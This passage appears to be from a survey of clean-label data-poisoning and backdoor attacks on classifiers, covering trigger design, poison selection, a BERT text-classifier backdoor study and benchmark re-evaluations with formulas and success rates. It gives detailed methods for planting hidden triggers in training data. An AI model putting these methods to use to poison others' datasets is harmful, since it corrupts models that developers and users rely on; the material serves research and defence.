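where $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. This is the feature collision of Shafahi and colleagues, with a triggered picture in place of the target. The victim never sees the trigger but learns to give the target class's label to the features it produces.

A single collision would work only for one source picture with the trigger in one position, so the attacker makes many poisons together. In each round, they draw new source pictures and paste the trigger at random positions. They then pair each poison with a triggered picture that is nearby in feature space and move the poison's features closer to that picture's. The poisons gradually spread over the region of feature space where triggered source pictures lie.

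Saha and colleagues tested this on an AlexNet pretrained on ImageNet, with every layer frozen except the last. The victim trained the last layer to separate two ImageNet classes, using 800 clean pictures of the target class plus 100 poisons. On new source pictures carrying the trigger, the poisoned model's accuracy averaged 43.7% over ten pairs of classes, compared with 98.7% for a clean model. It assigned the other 56.3% to the target class, although the trigger covered less than 2% of each picture. Its accuracy on clean pictures was 98.2%. A dirty-label attack with the same number of mislabelled pictures and a visible trigger lowered accuracy to 42.4%, so hiding the trigger barely weakened the attack.

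The attacker needs the victim's feature extractor, as well as pictures from both the source and target classes, but doesn't need the victim's own training pictures. The attack weakens as the victim retrains more of the network. With poisons made to match an earlier layer's features, accuracy on triggered pictures rose from 50.4% when the victim trained only the last layer to 64.6% when they trained the last three layers from scratch.

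It's also hard to make the trigger work on every class. In a 20-class test, the attack succeeded on 69.3% of triggered pictures from one chosen source class, but on only 30.7% when the pictures could come from any other class. Saha and colleagues explain that pictures from many classes vary too much for a small set of poisons to represent them all in feature space. Sleeper Agent is also limited to one source class at a time.

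*Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks* (2024) extends hidden triggers to real objects. It reports that unintended objects, and even whole classes, can activate the backdoor, which is a further problem for the attacker.

### Designing a trigger that fits the target class

The triggers described so far are arbitrary patterns. In *Narcissus*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) argue that such patterns need many poisons because they are unrelated to the target class. They also object that the attacker needs pictures from other classes, or a model trained on them, to compute an adversarial perturbation or a collision with a triggered picture. An attacker who contributes their own photographs to a face-recognition dataset can't see the other contributors' photographs and may not know who those contributors are.

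The attacker in *Narcissus* has pictures of the target class and public pictures for a similar task, which may come from entirely different classes. They train a surrogate on the public pictures and then briefly fine-tune it on the target class. For the attack on CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues used Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class dataset, as the public data and made sure that no class appeared in both. The attacker then looks for one pattern $\delta$ that makes the surrogate more confident about every picture in the target class:

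$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\delta}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{tgt}}}\ell(x+\delta,\,y^{\text{tgt}};\,\theta_{\text{sur}})$$

Here $D_{\text{tgt}}$ is the attacker's set of target-class pictures, $y^{\text{tgt}}$ is their label, and $\theta_{\text{sur}}$ are the surrogate's weights. The pattern must stay within the perturbation budget. The attacker adds it to a few of the pictures and gives them to the victim.

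Zeng and colleagues' trigger makes a bird picture look more like a bird to a network, whereas Turner and colleagues perturb the picture to look less like one. Zeng and colleagues reason that their pattern behaves like a robust feature of the class, so the victim's network links it to the label more readily than an arbitrary patch, even though the trigger seems less necessary when the picture is easier to classify. They also argue that the direction towards the inside of a class depends mainly on the pictures in that class, and much less on its boundaries with other classes, which would explain why the attacker doesn't need pictures from the other classes.

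With 25 poisons among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the trigger caused the victim model to classify 97.36% of test images from other classes as "bird". On a dataset of public figures' faces, three poisoned photographs gave a success rate of 99.89%. On Tiny-ImageNet, with pictures from a different dataset as the public data, 50 poisons among 100,000 images gave a success rate of 85.81%. The attacker limited the trigger's strength to 16/255 in the poisons but tripled it to 48/255 on test images. Zeng and colleagues justify this by saying that people check test inputs less closely than training data.

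The attack can work even if the surrogate hasn't been trained on the target class. The CIFAR-10 attack still reached 85.88% without fine-tuning on the bird pictures, and it also did worse than 97.36% with too much fine-tuning. Zeng and colleagues think too much fine-tuning hurts because the surrogate then fits the target-class pictures almost perfectly, which leaves little loss for the trigger to reduce.

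The attack also transferred well between architectures. Its success rate was between 82% and 100% in all nine combinations of three surrogate and three victim architectures. The best surrogate was GoogLeNet, the most accurate of the three, and matching the victim's architecture gave no consistent advantage. In contrast, unfamiliar architectures were a serious obstacle for the polytope and gradient-matching attacks.

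*DFB* (2023) objects that even *Narcissus* requires training data from the target class, and proposes an attack that requires knowing only what that class is.

### Training the trigger and the surrogate together

A pattern that makes a surrogate more confident in "bird" may also push pictures of other classes towards "bird" in a network trained without poisons. The pattern would then be an adversarial perturbation, and the poisoning would contribute little. In *COMBAT*, Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues describe *Narcissus* as quite similar to an adversarial attack. They had the same problem when they trained a network to generate triggers.

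In *COMBAT*, a generator network with weights $\phi$ produces a different faint pattern $r_\phi(x)$ for each picture $x$. Write $G_\phi(x)$ for the picture with its pattern added. The attacker alternates between two steps. In the first, they train a surrogate on clean pictures plus triggered pictures of the target class, as the victim will. In the second, they adjust the generator to lower

$$\sum_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(G_\phi(x),y^{\text{tgt}};\theta\big)+\lambda_1\|r_\phi(x)\|_2+\lambda_2\,\ell\big(G_\phi(x),y;\psi\big)\Big]$$

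where $\theta$ stands for the surrogate's current weights, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between the terms. The first term is low when the poisoned surrogate puts triggered pictures in the target class, and the second keeps the pattern small. The third uses a separate, clean classifier with weights $\psi$ and is low when this classifier still gives triggered pictures their correct labels. The generator therefore has to find patterns that fool a network trained on the poisons without fooling a clean one. The attacker also removes fine-grained detail from the pattern, because some detectors look for it.

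Alternating the two steps approximates the bilevel problem from the first section. Souri and colleagues also retrain their surrogate, but they use a fixed patch as the trigger, whereas *COMBAT* adapts the trigger to the way a poisoned network responds.

Huynh and colleagues report a success rate of 97.73% on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 10/255, which is smaller than in *Narcissus*, and without strengthening the trigger at test time. On ten ImageNet classes, the rate was 83.78%. But the attacker poisoned 5% of all training images, which on CIFAR-10 is half of the target class, or 2,500 images compared with 25 in *Narcissus*. The attacker also needed the full training set to train the generator and the surrogate. The surrogate had the same architecture as the victim. These assumptions suit an attacker who supplies a whole dataset rather than a few images.

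### Choosing which images to poison

An attacker can also choose which pictures to put the trigger on, without changing the trigger or otherwise altering the pictures. Some dogs are hard to recognise even in unaltered pictures, because of an unusual pose or background. Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues (2025), in *Wicked Oddities*, sort the target class by difficulty and poison the hardest pictures. They point out that dirty-label attacks work so well for a similar reason, because a cat labelled "dog" has no natural features that explain its label.

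Earlier selection methods measured difficulty by training a surrogate on the victim's full dataset. The attacker in *Wicked Oddities* supplies only the target class and knows nothing about the other classes or the victim's model. They pass their pictures through a public pretrained feature extractor $g$ and measure the cosine distance between each pair:

$$d(x_i,x_j)=1-\frac{g(x_i)\cdot g(x_j)}{\|g(x_i)\|\,\|g(x_j)\|}$$

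This distance is 0 when two feature vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The score of a picture is its mean distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours in the target class:

$$s(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}d(x,x_i)$$

The attacker poisons the pictures with the highest scores.

Suppose four dog pictures have two features each, and $k=2$. All four feature vectors have length 5, so the distance between two pictures is $1-d/25$, where $d$ is the dot product of their vectors. For pictures A and B, $d=20$, so the distance is $1-20/25=0.2$.

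| Picture | Features | Distances to the two nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 0) | 0.20 (B), 0.40 (C) | 0.30 |
| B | (4, 3) | 0.04 (C), 0.20 (A) | 0.12 |
| C | (3, 4) | 0.04 (B), 0.40 (A) | 0.22 |
| D | (−3, 4) | 0.72 (C), 1.00 (B) | 0.86 |

An attacker who can poison one picture would choose D. A trigger on B, which has the lowest score, would probably be wasted because the network can learn B's label from pictures like C.

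An unusual picture may not be hard to classify, so Nguyen and colleagues compared their score with EL2N, a measure of difficulty based on how far a trained network's predictions are from the correct label. For one class of CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.504. The pretrained features account for only about a quarter of the variation in EL2N, but the attacker needs to find only a few hundred hard pictures and doesn't have to rank the whole class accurately.

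The next table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 when the attacker poisoned 5% of the target class, or 250 images, and the victim trained a ResNet18. The three triggers are a small patch (BadNets), a faint cartoon blended over the whole image (Blended) and faint stripes (SIG). The self-supervised and supervised extractors were both ResNet50s pretrained on ImageNet.

| How the attacker chose the pictures | BadNets | Blended | SIG |
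|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.81% | 28.94% | 50.28% |
| Self-supervised features | 86.24% | 44.64% | 76.35% |
| Supervised features | 90.01% | 47.68% | 81.65% |
| Loss of a surrogate trained on the target class and public images | 82.34% | 42.99% | 72.93% |

In the last row, the attacker trained a surrogate to tell the target class from a mixture of Tiny-ImageNet pictures, then chose the images with the highest loss. This method took more work than using a ready-made extractor and gave worse results for all three triggers.

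The chosen pictures also worked on networks unlike the attacker's ResNet50. When the victim trained a vision transformer, selection raised the success rate from 11.26% to 47.20% for the patch and from 35.55% to 45.00% for the stripes. Selection also helped when the attacker had only a fifth of the target class's pictures to choose from, raising the rate for the stripes from 45.27% to 68.92%.

Nguyen and colleagues compare their method with an earlier one that trains on all the classes and selects by loss. With 10% of the target class poisoned, supervised features beat the loss-based method with all three triggers. Self-supervised features did worse than it with the blended trigger, reaching 52.90% against 58.20%. The paper says the earlier method does not outperform theirs, but its comparison lists 66.45% for self-supervised features with this trigger, which is the figure it reports elsewhere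 for 20% of the class.

### When the pretrained model knows a different kind of image

CIFAR-10 shows everyday objects and animals, much as ImageNet does. Nguyen and colleagues also attacked GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, to test the attack on images less familiar to the extractor. With 5% of the target class poisoned, self-supervised features raised the success rate for the stripes from 47.63% to 54.85%, a gain of about 7 percentage points, compared with 26 on CIFAR-10. Supervised features raised it to 51.76%. The patch barely worked however the attacker chose the images, with a success rate of at most 10.37%.

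When half of the target class was poisoned, the rate on photographs of public figures rose from 29.31% to 62.09% with self-supervised features and to 40.37% with supervised ones. On sketches of ImageNet objects, selection raised the rate from 28.71% to 39.21%. Supervised features were better on CIFAR-10, and self-supervised ones were usually better on less familiar images. A network trained on ImageNet's labels may discard details that don't help separate those classes, such as differences between two faces.

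This use of a pretrained model requires much less accuracy than feature collision does. A colliding poison fails if the victim's network separates its features from the target's, but a picture chosen because it is unusual only has to be somewhat harder than average for the victim. If the extractor ranks pictures badly, the attacker does about as well as by choosing at random.

### Combining selection with *Narcissus*

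Choosing which images to poison can also strengthen purpose-made triggers. When Nguyen and colleagues put the *Narcissus* trigger on 25 CIFAR-10 images, the success rate was 56.16% with random images, 89.65% with hard ones and 13.06% with easy ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, the rates were 90.40% with random images, 95.78% with hard ones and 1.88% with easy ones.

The low success rates with easy pictures suggest that the *Narcissus* trigger rarely fools a network on its own, and that the victim has to learn it from the poisons. This is some evidence against the objection that the trigger is mostly an adversarial perturbation, because a perturbation that fooled clean networks should work about equally well whichever pictures the attacker poisoned.

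The 56.16% is also far below the 97.36% that Zeng and colleagues reported for 25 random pictures and the same victim architecture. The choice of target class may explain part of the gap, since Zeng and colleagues attacked the "bird" class and Nguyen and colleagues used airplanes in their main CIFAR-10 experiments.

### Using CLIP when data are limited

CLIP is a public model trained to match images with their captions. Because it can compare a picture with any written label, an attacker can use it to judge whether a picture fits its class without training a model or seeing the other classes. In 2024, Ziqiang Li and colleagues used CLIP to guide backdoor attacks when the attacker has limited access to the training data. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Li's team found attacks impractical when the attacker had data from only one class, because they either rarely succeeded or were too easy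 to notice.

Nguyen and colleagues tested two ways of choosing pictures with CLIP, poisoning 10% of a CIFAR-10 class. In the first, they chose the pictures that matched their class name least well. In the second, they used CLIP's image features to compute the same neighbour score as before. With the stripes, the success rate was 71.80% for the first method and 65.48% for the second, compared with 60.54% for random pictures and 80.59% for the self-supervised extractor. Both methods beat random selection with all three triggers, but most of the image-only models did better. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that CLIP misses visual details that are absent from captions, and note that it is poor at distinguishing similar dog breeds or different people's faces.

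### Choosing texts to poison

The same idea works for text classifiers. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) considers an attacker who can read the victim's whole training set. The attacker fine-tunes BERT, a pretrained language model, on this set and checks how much probability this surrogate gives to the correct label of each text in the target class. They then add the trigger to the texts whose correct label gets the lowest probability. These are often texts that the surrogate misclassifies, such as a positive film review full of negative words. The trigger can be a fixed sentence, a few rare words, an unusual sentence structure or a biblical style.

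Kirci and Gursoy poisoned 2% of the training texts in each of the 48 combinations of four triggers, three datasets and four victim models. The attack's average success rate rose from 42.2% with random texts to 67.7% with the least probable ones. Choosing texts near the surrogate's decision threshold helped less, with averages of 55.2% just above it and 53.1% just below.

Part of this gain comes from victim models that seem not to have trained properly. In one combination with random texts, a model choosing between two labels was right on only 49.9% of clean texts, and the backdoor never worked. The backdoor also never worked in five others, all on a hate-speech dataset. Clean accuracy was 86.0% in all five, about four points lower than without poisoning, which suggests that these models gave every text the same label. Without these six combinations, the average with random texts is 48.2%,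 and selection adds about 20 percentage points instead of 25.5.

The benefit also depends on the victim's architecture. For victims that also used BERT, the average rose from 42% to 72%. For LSTMs, an older type of network that the researchers trained from scratch, it rose only from 58% to 61%. The reverse mismatch can be worse. When the attacker used an LSTM to choose the film reviews for an attack on RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, the success rate was 5%, compared with 90% when the attacker used BERT.

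## Can a clean-label attack work without any model?

The simplest clean-label backdoor needs no model. The attacker adds one fixed pattern to some images of the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. Turner and colleagues found that this rarely worked with a small patch, even when a quarter of the class's images had it. Without a model, the attacker needs a pattern that networks learn more easily, and has to choose it without testing it on a network.

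### A sine wave as the trigger

Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, spread the trigger faintly over the whole picture. Their attack, SIG, assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the victim's network and can alter only some pictures of the target class. For photographs of traffic signs, the change to the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ is

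$$v(i,j)=\Delta\sin\left(\frac{2\pi jf}{m}\right)$$

where $m$ is the number of columns, $f$ is the number of waves across the picture and $\Delta$ is their height. The result is a set of slightly lighter and darker vertical bands. For handwritten digits, which have a plain dark background, Barni and colleagues used a ramp that brightens gradually from left to right. The ramp did not suit the traffic signs because networks had trouble detecting it among their textures.

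SIG needs many poisons. With "4" as the target class, the attack success rate was 69% when 40% of that class carried the ramp, 67% at 30% and 23% at 20%. Below 20%, success fell quickly. But if nearly the whole class were poisoned, the network could rely on the pattern alone and fail to recognise clean pictures of the class. With 20% of a traffic-sign class poisoned, the success rate ranged from 26% to 73% across four target signs at the weakest test strength. These figures overstate the attack's success, because Barni and colleagues averaged them over the seven signs that were easiest to attack out of 15.

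### Deriving a pattern from the statistics of images

Barni and colleagues chose their trigger patterns by judgement and left finding the best one to later work. Yang and colleagues derived theirs, called Checkerboard, from a measure of how much a pattern stands out. The poisoned pictures differ but share the trigger, and a network should learn the trigger more easily if it differs strongly from the ways ordinary pictures vary.

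Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of natural images, which records how much each pixel varies and how the pixels vary together. Adding a pattern $\delta$ at strength $\varepsilon$ moves the average picture by $\varepsilon\delta$ and leaves the variation unchanged. For any direction $w$, Fisher's discriminant ratio compares the squared shift along $w$ with the variance along $w$. Yang and colleagues take the direction that separates clean and triggered pictures best:

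$$\max_{w}\;\frac{(\varepsilon\,w\cdot\delta)^2}{2\,w^{\top}\Sigma w}\;=\;\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

The attacker should therefore choose the pattern that maximises $\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, with every entry between −1 and 1.

Suppose a picture has only two pixels, each with a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Brightening both pixels gives $\delta=(1,1)$ and a score of about 1.05. Brightening one and darkening the other gives $\delta=(1,-1)$ and a score of 20. Both patterns change each pixel by the same amount, but the second scores higher because neighbouring pixels in natural pictures often brighten or darken together and rarely move in opposite directions.

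An attacker without data doesn't know $\Sigma$, so Yang and colleagues make two simplifications. They change all three colour channels equally, which leaves one number $g_i$ per pixel, and they assume that neighbouring pixels in natural images tend to be similar. The score then becomes

$$\lambda\sum_{(i,j)}(g_i-g_j)^2+\beta\sum_i g_i^2$$

The first sum is over all horizontally or vertically adjacent pairs of pixels, and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. Since each $g_i$ lies between −1 and 1, each squared difference is at most 4 and each square is at most 1. A checkerboard of +1 and −1 reaches both limits everywhere, so it is optimal for any positive $\lambda$ and $\beta$. The only other optimum is the same checkerboard with the signs swapped.

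A two-by-two pixel grid has four neighbouring pairs. The table gives the first sum for three patterns, with $\lambda=1$. The second sum is 4 for all three.

| Pattern | Top row | Bottom row | Score from neighbours | Score if diagonal pairs count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | +1, +1 | +1, +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stripes | +1, +1 | −1, −1 | 8 | 16 |
| Checkerboard | +1, −1 | −1, +1 | 16 | 16 |

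The last column shows how much the answer depends on which pixels count as neighbours. Diagonal pixels match in a checkerboard but differ in stripes, so in a large image stripes score higher once a diagonal pair counts for more than about half as much as an adjacent one. Yang and colleagues leave out the diagonals because including them would require choosing that weight.

### Does a higher score make a pattern easier to learn?

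The derivation doesn't prove that a network will learn the checkerboard best, so Yang and colleagues compared eight patterns on CIFAR-10. For each pattern, they poisoned 20 of the 50,000 training images with a perturbation budget of 10/255 and used the same budget at test time.

| Pattern | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Random colour noise | 0.64% |
| Random light and dark pixels | 4.15% |
| Optimised with measured image statistics, colours free to differ | 10.23% |
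| Optimised with measured image statistics, all colours changed equally | 93.48% |
| Horizontal stripes, one pixel wide | 58.44% |
| Vertical stripes, one pixel wide | 84.01% |
| Checkerboard of two-by-two blocks | 33.93% |
| Checkerboard of single pixels | 95.72% |

The assumption about neighbours works well here. A pattern calculated from the real statistics of all 50,000 images looked much like a checkerboard and did slightly worse than one. The restriction to equal colour changes matters more, since success was only 10.23% without it.

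The score is poor at predicting how well the other patterns work, though. In random light and dark pixels, both kinds of stripes and the two-by-two blocks, about half of the neighbouring pairs have one light and one dark pixel, so neighbours contribute about half as much to their scores as to the checkerboard's. But their success rates range from 4% to 84%. Regularity probably helps, because a convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image. A repeating pattern gives a filter similar input everywhere, even after the victim's software has randomly cropped the image.

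### Comparison with attacks that use a model

Yang and colleagues also compared Checkerboard with nine earlier attacks, five of which appear in the next table. SIG uses no model. *Narcissus* optimises its trigger on a surrogate, and *COMBAT* trains a trigger generator and a surrogate together. GenBound, from *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), combines an adversarial perturbation with noise that networks learn easily. BAAT, from *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2023), alters pictures with a pretrained image editor.

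Attacks that needed a surrogate model used a ResNet-18, the same architecture as the victim. Perturbations were limited to 16/255 on the ImageNet subset and 10/255 on the other datasets, except for BAAT, which has no such limit. CelebA-8 consists of celebrity faces in eight classes, based on make-up, smiling and whether the mouth is open.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 20 poisons | CIFAR-100, 50 poisons | CelebA-8, 20 poisons | 100 ImageNet classes, 520 poisons |
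|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 95.72% | 96.39% | 100.00% | 83.76% |
| *COMBAT* | 6.08% | 4.77% | 36.45% | 57.68% |
| *Narcissus* | 0.53% | 11.42% | 8.29% | 10.25% |
| GenBound | 10.18% | 8.04% | 47.82% | 1.37% |
| SIG | 0.36% | 0.35% | 7.17% | 0.11% |
| BAAT | 34.99% | 83.30% | 37.01% | 93.40% |

Networks trained on clean data classified at most 5.2% of checkerboarded pictures as the target class, so the victims must have learned the trigger from the poisons. On CIFAR-10, a single poisoned image was enough for a success rate of 74.41%. Making the poisons took less than 0.1 seconds, as it did for SIG, while most of the optimised attacks took between about 17 minutes and 28 hours.

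The comparison puts the optimised attacks at a disadvantage because it tests them outside the settings they were designed for. Zeng and colleagues allowed *Narcissus* a budget of 16/255 and tripled the trigger's strength at test time, while *COMBAT* originally poisoned 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. Yang and colleagues ran a second comparison on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons, using the other attacks' published settings and a budget of 16/255 for Checkerboard. Checkerboard reached 100%, BAAT 95.12%, GenBound 93.1%, SIG 92.5% and *COMBAT* 92.18%. An attacker who can poison a tenth of the class can therefore do about as well with a hand-picked sine wave as with a trained generator. Checkerboard's advantage is that it needs few poisoned images.

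*Narcissus* reached 50.1% in this second comparison, far below the 97.36% that Zeng and colleagues reported for 25 poisons. The target class was airplanes, as in Nguyen and colleagues' tests, where *Narcissus* fell short by a similar amount.

The comparison also omits *DFB*, which reports a 98.8% success rate on CIFAR-10 with 50 poisons and a trigger strengthened at test time. The attack needs none of the victim's data, but the attacker still trains two networks on public images, one to recognise the target class and one to generate patterns that hide that class's features.

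### Different victims

Because the trigger doesn't come from a surrogate, it can't overfit to one architecture, which is an advantage over Turner and colleagues' surrogate-based attack. When Zhu, Li and colleagues made poisons for that attack with a VGG-16, it succeeded 86.99% of the time on another VGG-16 and 65.78% on a ResNet-18.

Checkerboard still works better on some architectures than on others. With 20 poisons on CIFAR-10, its success rate was between 89% and 99% on four convolutional networks, but only 50.23% and 35.77% on two transformers trained from scratch. With 100 poisons, the transformers' rates rose to 76.06% and 53.58%. Yang and colleagues suggest that transformers need more data than CIFAR-10 provides, since the two they tested also classified clean images less accurately.

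The fine-tuning results fit that explanation. Yang and colleagues took three networks pretrained on ImageNet and updated all their layers on the 100-class subset, with 520 poisons. The attack succeeded on 82.13% of triggered images with a ResNet-50, 84.51% with a ConvNeXt-S and 79.21% with a Swin-T, a transformer. These rates are close to the 83.76% for a network trained from scratch, so good starting features did not protect the victim. Strengthening the trigger by half at test time raised the rates for all three pretrained networks above 91%.

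However, the networks' pretraining had already covered the subset's classes, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a victim adapts a network to a new task. Yang and colleagues also didn't test linear transfer learning. With a frozen extractor, the victim's last layer can learn the trigger only if the extractor already responds to it, and an attacker with no model couldn't check whether it does.

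### Larger pictures and compressed ones

On the ImageNet subset, 520 poisoned images are only 0.4% of the training set but 40% of the target class. An attacker who contributes a few pictures to a large collection could not poison that much of a class. The attack's success rate fell from 83.76% to 59.23% when the attacker poisoned 460 images instead of 520. Reducing the perturbation budget from 16/255 to 12/255 lowered it to 50.34%.

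BAAT did better on this dataset, with 93.40%. Its pretrained editor repaints pictures as oil paintings, or gives people in photographs an unusual hairstyle such as a purple hi-top. The altered picture still fits its label, and the rare style or hairstyle serves as the trigger. The attacker uses the pretrained model to make large changes that still look plausible, which no simple formula can do, rather than to predict the victim's features. But the poisons differ far more from their originals than a perturbation budget would allow, so BAAT and Checkerboard don't work under the same limit. In their own experiments, Zhu, Li and colleagues poisoned 80% of the target class.

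Compression is a more basic problem for Checkerboard. JPEG discards fine detail, including the rapid alternation that makes the pattern stand out. When Yang and colleagues compressed images at quality settings from 50 to 85, the attack's success rate fell below 1% on both CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet subset. At a setting of 95, it was 44.77% on CIFAR-10 and 53.68% on the ImageNet subset. The two-by-two blocks survive compression better but are harder to learn. At a setting of 85, they succeeded 47.54% of the time on CIFAR-10 with 100 poisons, and 40.83% on the ImageNet subset with half of the target class poisoned. Checkerboard is therefore a poor choice for an attacker whose images will be compressed before training, even though the formula ranks it highest.

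### Why triggerless attacks are different

General facts about images can be enough to find a trigger that many networks will learn, but Checkerboard only works if the attacker can add that trigger to the test input. A triggerless attacker has to know which changes to a dog picture will make a network treat it like one particular photograph, and this can't be worked out from the smoothness of natural images. Checkerboard therefore doesn't replace feature collision or gradient matching.

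### Noise that makes data useless

Some attacks that lower a classifier's overall accuracy can also work without a model. People may want to use such an attack on their own photographs, so that a company that collects them can't train on them. Earlier methods used surrogate models to calculate a different perturbation for each training image. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) examined four of these methods in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* and found that a linear classifier could identify each image's class from the perturbation alone with at least 91.5% accuracy, compared with 49.9% for a linear classifier on clean CIFAR-10 images. The perturbations gave the network a shortcut to the label, so it learned little about the images themselves.

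Yu, Zhang and colleagues made such shortcuts without a surrogate or any images. They assigned each class a random corner of a high-dimensional cube and scattered points around it. They turned each point into a faint image by repeating each of its coordinates over a small square of pixels, then added one of these images to each training picture of the class. A ResNet-18 trained on the result classified 13.54% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, down from 94.69%. The best surrogate-based method lowered accuracy further, to 6.25%, but making the synthetic noise took under three seconds instead of about an hour. Without the repeated squares, the noise failed when the victim randomly cropped and flipped the images.

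This noise has a different weakness from Checkerboard's. It has to be added to almost all the training images. With noise on 80% of the images, accuracy was 86.3%, about the same as the 86.5% from training on the clean 20% alone. The network learned almost nothing from the noisy images, but it still learned from the clean ones. The method can still protect individual people. When Yu, Zhang and colleagues altered all the training photographs of 50 people in a dataset of 10,575, the network recognised those people 13.6% of the time and everyone else more than 80% of the time.

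Later work revised this explanation by showing that a shortcut doesn't have to be linear. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023) describes noise that works even though a linear classifier reaches only 39.58% accuracy on it. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) goes back to using models to build the noise, but uses only linear classifiers instead of a deep surrogate.

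## How much of the reported success survives realistic tests?

The success rates described so far come from different networks, datasets, perturbation budgets and numbers of poisons, so they don't show which attack is strongest or how any of them would perform elsewhere. In 2021, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested six attacks under the same conditions and found much lower success rates than the original papers reported. Researchers have since used their benchmark to test new attacks and re-examine old ones, most recently in a September 2026 revision of the study by Xu and colleagues.

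### The common benchmark

Each trial uses a randomly chosen target, a class the attacker wants for it, and base images, also chosen at random. Every attack is tested on the same choices and may change each pixel by at most 8/255. Most figures are averages over 100 trials.

The transfer-learning test on CIFAR-10 uses feature extractors pretrained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of similar small images in 100 other classes. The victim freezes the extractor and trains a new last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, of which 25 are poisons. The attacker has one pretrained ResNet-18, which the victim also uses in the white-box test. In the black-box test, the victim uses a VGG11 or a MobileNetV2, and the benchmark averages the results for these two networks.

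A second version uses TinyImageNet, with 100 classes for pretraining and the other 100 for training the last layer. The attacker has a VGG16 and may make 250 poisons, half of the base class. For victims who train from scratch, the attacker makes 500 poisons on CIFAR-10 or 250 on TinyImageNet.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, white-box | CIFAR-10, black-box | TinyImageNet, white-box | TinyImageNet, black-box | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
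|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 49% | 2% | 1.3% | 4% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 14% | 1% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 100% | 10.5% | 2.3% | 44% |
| Gradient matching (*Witches' Brew*) | – | – | – | – | 26% | 32% |
| Turner and colleagues' backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 3% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 0% |

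Bullseye Polytope loses nine-tenths of its success when the victim uses a different network from the attacker's. The target, the poisons and the victim's training data are the same in both tests, so the drop measures how much the attacker gained from having the victim's feature extractor. Feature collision's success rate falls by fewer percentage points on CIFAR-10, but only because it started at 22%.

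The black-box success rates on CIFAR-10 are too close together to rank the attacks, since each has a standard error of about two percentage points. Some of these successes may also be ordinary mistakes. Without poisons, the two black-box victims misclassify about 20% and 25% of test images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 2.5% of random targets would be classified as the attacker's chosen class anyway. Turner and colleagues' backdoor, designed for victims who train from scratch, did no better against the attacker's own network than against unfamiliar ones, as one would expect if many of its successes were ordinary mistakes. Xu and colleagues excluded 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of target and wrong class from their own experiments because a clean network already made the desired mistake.

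When the victim trains from scratch, gradient matching is the only attack that works on CIFAR-10. Its average success rate is 26%, with 45% on ResNet-18 (the attacker's own architecture), 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11. On TinyImageNet, Bullseye Polytope scored 12 points higher than gradient matching, although it was designed for transfer learning. The TinyImageNet figures come from only 25 trials, so the difference could be chance.

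### Changing one condition at a time

Schwarzschild and colleagues also recreated the conditions of four original papers as closely as they could, then changed one condition at a time. They used random targets and classes throughout.

| Condition | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Turner and colleagues' backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original paper | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
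| Victim's network trained with random crops and flips, using SGD | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| Victim uses a ResNet-18 | 4% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
| Perturbation budget of 8/255 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Extractor pretrained on CIFAR-100 | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| Victim's architecture differs from the attacker's | 4% | 16% | 86% | 2% |
| Target image flipped left to right | 7% | 40% | – | – |

The attacker lacks the victim's model only in the test with a different architecture. The other changes make the attack harder even for an attacker who has it. Much of the original success therefore depended on favourable conditions as well as on knowing the victim's features.

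SGD and Adam are common optimisers, the rules for updating a network's weights from gradients. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that networks trained with SGD are much harder to poison, but their results support this only for Convex Polytope. With crops and flips, its success rate was 37% under Adam and 12% under SGD, while feature collision succeeded 42% of the time under Adam and 51% under SGD. For feature collision, the crops, flips and rescaling of the data seem to explain the whole drop from 92%. The success rate of Turner and colleagues' backdoor fell to 1%, but Schwarzschild and colleagues put the trigger in only one corner of the image, and copying it to all four is a known remedy.

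The original tests of feature collision and the hidden trigger used variants of AlexNet, which few victims would choose today. Both attacks did far worse on a ResNet-18. The hidden trigger succeeded 18% of the time when the attacker made the poisons on the victim's network, but only 2% of the time when the attacker made them on an AlexNet. Having the right network presumably accounts for the difference.

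Feature collision also does worse under the tighter perturbation budget, which rules out the 30% overlay of the target that it used against end-to-end fine-tuning. Convex Polytope's success rate falls by only eight percentage points under the same limit. Schwarzschild and colleagues show one of feature collision's original poisons, an unrecognisable cat, and argue that some "clean-label" attacks are not really clean-label.

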